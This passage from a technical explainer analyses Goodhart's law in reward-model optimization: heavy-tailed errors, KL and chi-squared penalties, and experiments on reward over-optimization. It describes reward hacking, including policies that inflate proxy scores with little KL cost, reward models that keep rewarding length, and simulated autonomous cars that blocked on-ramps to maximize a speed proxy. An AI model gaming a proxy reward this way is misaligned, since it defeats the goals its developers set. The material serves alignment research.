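which is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. The rule is severe. A correlation of 0.9 would permit selecting only the top 48%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

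The rule is best treated as a heuristic for cases where the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is bounded. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the error and the true value both follow power laws, the rule limits selection to about one option in 256, but the harmful effect appears only at around one in four million. For normal distributions with equal variances, the rule would forbid any selection, even though the option with the highest score is always the best pick in that case.

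### What "harmful" and "catastrophic" mean here

When the error is independent of the true value, selecting for high scores never gives a worse average than not selecting. To see why, fix the error at some value x. The option then passes the threshold exactly when V ≥ t − x, and

E[V | V ≥ t − x] ≥ E[V].

This holds for every x, so it also holds on average. The same argument applies to picking the highest score among n options, because once an option's error and all the other options' scores are fixed, that option wins only if its true value is high enough.

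So when El-Mhamdi and Hoang call over-optimization harmful in these cases, they can only mean that it is worse than moderate selection. A negative correlation is a reason to be wary of selecting more strictly, but it does not show that the selection so far has failed. In the good-or-bad example with power-law error, the correlation is already negative at a threshold of 2, where the share of good options is highest.

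The correlation between U and V can fall towards zero while the mean true value keeps rising, so the fall is not necessarily a warning. If V and X are normal with variance 1, the correlation is 0.71 across all options, about 0.30 in the top 1% and about 0.19 in the top millionth. The mean true value in these groups rises from 0 to 1.9 and then to 3.5. The correlation falls because the top scores are close together, so they carry little information about which of the top options is best.

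Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this case "benign". They also redefine weak and strong Goodhart by the mean true value instead of the correlation. Weak Goodhart means that the mean stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong Goodhart means that it goes to the minimum. Strong Goodhart in this sense cannot happen under independence, because the mean never falls below E[V]. They class all cases where the true value and the error are both light-tailed as benign, but exponential error with a uniform true value is an exception, because the mean levels off below the maximum.

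A commenter on Kwa and Thomas's original work objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that it suggests a result much worse than average, whereas under the theorem the chooser only ends up back at the starting point. The commenter feared that an AI company might take the theorem as proof that the worst case does no harm.

The authors replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. They added that the starting point may be bad. If an alignment method adds nothing to a model's true value, the model is no better aligned than before, and if it is powerful enough, even a random outcome could be a disaster. They agreed, however, that their theorems do not allow anything worse than E[V]. The result can be worse than E[V] only if the error depends on the true value.

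## Dependent errors and KL penalties

Developers of language models rely on an imperfect score when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on human judgements to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The score U is a proxy for the true quality V. To limit the damage from its errors, developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Training then tries to maximize

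E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model's distribution of responses, π is the trained model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses y:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model is zero if they behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that the starting model rarely gave. Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, has a KL divergence from the starting model of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

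### Why a heavy tail defeats the penalty

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target, however high, some policy has a mean score above the target and a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. (A policy here is simply a distribution of responses.)

To construct one, choose a high threshold t and write S_U(t) for the chance that the starting model's score exceeds it. Multiply the probability of every response above t by the same factor, so that their total probability becomes c/t, and scale down the other responses to compensate. The responses above t score at least t, so they add at least about c to the mean. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

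(c/t)·ln(1/S_U(t)).

Because a heavy tail falls more slowly than every exponential, ln(1/S_U(t)) grows more slowly than t, and the cost goes to zero.

Suppose S_U(x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, and take c = 10. Scores above t average 1.5t, so the mean rises by about 15 at any high threshold.

| Threshold t | Chance of a score above t, before | Chance after | Rise in mean score | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
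| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

If a score is normally distributed with variance 1, shifting the whole distribution raises its mean by 15 with the smallest possible KL divergence, which is 15²/2, or about 112 nats. Best-of-n would need roughly 10⁴⁹ responses to have that KL divergence.

The true value V hardly changes under the low-KL policy. If V is standard normal under the starting model, a policy with KL divergence K from that model can shift the mean of V by at most √(2K), which is about 0.024 for K = 0.0003 nats. Almost all of the 15-point gain is therefore error. This argument does not assume that the error is independent of V.

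The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. In the example, the starting model produces a score above 1,000 once in a billion responses, so a few million training samples would probably not include one. Kwa and colleagues think that, under a fixed β, the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which may allow true value to grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. When rare but enormous errors dominate the mean score, making those errors larger can raise it more than keeping ordinary responses good.

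### Light tails and the chi-squared penalty

Kwa and colleagues also proved a reassuring counterpart. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, the mean true value of the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β)·e^(X/β),

independence lets the two factors act separately, and the distribution of V changes exactly as it would without any error. If V and X are both standard normal, the mean true value of the best policy is √K, so 9 nats buy a gain of 3. The argument does need tails lighter than every exponential. With exponential error, no best policy exists once β is as small as the average error, because the mean of e^(X/β) is then infinite.

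A different penalty gives a guarantee without independence or light tails. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1,

which averages the probability ratio itself, whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the KL cost from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raises χ² from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

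Write r for the correlation between score and true value under the starting model, σ_U and σ_V for their standard deviations, and ΔU and ΔV for the changes in their means. For any positive r, the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues is

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r)·[ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

To see why it holds, let u and v be the score and the true value, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then u = r·v + w, where w is uncorrelated with v and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the mean of w by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), so any further rise in the score must come from v.

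The guarantee quickly becomes uninformative as the number of samples grows. For a normal score with r = 0.9, best-of-10 raises the true value by at least 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 1.39 if score and true value are jointly normal. For best-of-100 the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. More generally, a policy with a small χ² cannot make any response much more common than before, so the method suits starting models that already give good responses fairly often.

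Laidlaw and colleagues tested the chi-squared and KL penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Training raised this score to 16.94 with the best setting of the chi-squared penalty and to 16.81 with the best setting of the KL penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16.

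### What experiments have found

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined whether the errors of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, are heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power law from the largest observations.

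The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's. Kwa and colleagues searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean score by only about 0.03, so this search did not find a way to inflate the score with little KL divergence.

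These measurements are of scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed score strong evidence of light-tailed error, but this inference is less safe if true values have a heavy lower tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that if the score U stays moderate when the true value V is disastrously low, the error X = U − V is also heavy-tailed.

An earlier experiment had already shown true quality falling under strong optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. As they optimized harder against a proxy, the true score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, their formulas for the gain in true score were

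- d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n
- d·(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the penalty strength. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping early. The true score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

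Independent normal errors would give a straight line in d, as in the √K example, so they cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reward model scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Kwa and colleagues likewise think that dependence between error and true value explains the result, because the reward models they measured had light tails. They leave open the possibility that the models in Gao and colleagues' experiment had heavy-tailed errors. Either explanation could account for a fall from a peak, since independent heavy-tailed error can also produce one. But if error is independent of true value, selecting for high scores never takes the mean true value below its starting level, however heavy or light the tails are. The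 drop from 16.37 to 9.16 in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence of dependence. It is not proof, because reinforcement learning does not select purely by score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true values, and used proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to select the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The highest true gain from each proxy grew roughly like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. This matches their theoretical model, in which true values are normally distributed and the KL budget should grow in proportion to ln M. For the smallest proxy, however, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M).

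Their results describe the height of the peak but little of the decline beyond it. They also did not test the tails of the errors. In 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi still listed measuring tails in real applications as future work.

### When the error depends on the true value

If the error can depend on the true value, selection can do unlimited harm even when the score is unbiased. In an example from Kwa and Thomas, V has density ½e^(−|v|), so good and bad options are equally common. The error is zero when v ≥ 0 and ±(v² − v) when v < 0, with each sign equally likely, so it averages zero at every true value.

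A bad option with a positive error scores v + (v² − v) = v². An option can therefore pass a positive threshold t in two ways. It can be worth at least t, which has probability ½e^(−t), or it can be worth −√t or less and have a positive error, which has probability ¼e^(−√t). The second probability falls far more slowly as t grows.

| Threshold t | Share of all options that pass | Share of passing options that are bad | Mean true value of passing options |
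|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 79% | −1.3 |
| 9 | 1.3% | 99.5% | −3.9 |
| 25 | 0.17% | almost 100% | −6.0 |

At t = 25, only about four in a billion of the selected options are worth more than −5. As t grows, their mean true value goes to minus infinity. Mild selection still helps, so a chooser who tested the score only at low thresholds would see nothing wrong.

The errors in this example get larger as options get worse, which a chooser might notice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst-case theorem shows that the same failure can occur without this warning sign. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, and only the shape of its tail changes. The tail falls like x⁻⁴ for the best options, and its decay approaches x⁻³ as options get worse. The mean true value among the top scorers again goes to minus infinity.

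They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. The proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true score, but the setting that maximized the proxy had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

Dependence can do harm even when it makes the errors smaller. Kwa and colleagues start with a standard normal true value V and an independent normal error with standard deviation 2. In this case, stronger selection raises the mean true value without limit. They then remove the error for options with V outside the range from −1 to 1. This makes the score more accurate but selection much worse, because ordinary options can still reach a high score through a lucky error, while excellent options no longer can.

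At a threshold of 5, ordinary options outnumber those truly worth 5 or more by about 19,000 to one. The mean true value of the selected options is 0.36, compared with 1.16 when the error was independent. Kwa and colleagues state that this mean goes to 0 as the threshold rises, but a direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because ordinary options with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold. Their main point still holds, because the mean no longer grows without limit.

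Majka and El-Mhamdi study two kinds of dependence. In one, V and X are jointly normal with covariance C, and the expected true value at a score of u is

u·(Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C).

They assume that V has the larger variance, which makes the numerator positive. The mean true value then grows without limit, so this is another of their "benign" cases. Without that assumption, C can be below −Var(V), and selection then lowers the true value. But this happens only if score and true value are negatively correlated before selection.

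They also conclude that a positive covariance reduces the expected true value. This is correct at a fixed score, but a positive covariance increases the expected true value when a fixed fraction of top scorers is selected. If Var(V) = 4 and Var(X) = 1, raising the covariance C from 0 to 1 lowers the expected true value per point of score from 0.80 to 0.71. The higher covariance also spreads the scores out, so the mean true value of the top 1% by score rises by about 6%.

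In their other case, V is exponential with mean 1, the error has a power-law tail S(x), and large errors tend to occur when V is small. As the threshold t rises, the mean true value of the selected options eventually falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, at about the same rate as S(t). This is "strong" Goodhart in their redefined sense.

As the threshold rises, the mean true value falls faster if the error tail is lighter. At a threshold of 100, it is about 0.0001 if S(x) = x⁻² and about 0.000001 if S(x) = x⁻³. This is because fewer options pass the threshold when the tail is lighter, so it doesn't contradict the rule that light tails are safer. If the chooser instead selects a fixed share, such as the top millionth, the mean true value is about 0.000001 in both cases.

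### Is independence a reasonable assumption?

A commenter on Kwa and Thomas's original work argued that independence is implausible because people choose a proxy based on how well it works in familiar conditions. In other conditions, the proxy may be unrelated or negatively related to the true value. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. A human expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but still be fooled by one designed to manipulate the reader.

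Laidlaw and colleagues describe a similar failure in a traffic simulation, where a few autonomous cars learned to maximize average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated among typical human drivers. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely but left other cars stuck. The true reward became about 25 times worse.

Kwa and Thomas largely accept the objection. Their follow-up, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, calls independence probably the weakest part of the earlier work. The 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues adds that independence seems not to hold in practice, and that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make the theorems false.

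The objection weakens the reassuring results more than the warnings. The theorem that light-tailed error lets true value grow without limit requires independence, as does the guarantee that selection never does worse than no selection, but the theorem about heavy-tailed scores and KL penalties does not require it. If error and true value are dependent, the outcome of strong selection depends largely on what the options with the largest errors are like, which cannot be determined from the tail of the error alone.

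Some proxies fail even without noise. Neth (2026) explains in *Against Proxy Optimization* how maximizing a proxy that omits some of the things people value can push the omitted things to their lowest possible level when everything competes for the same resources.
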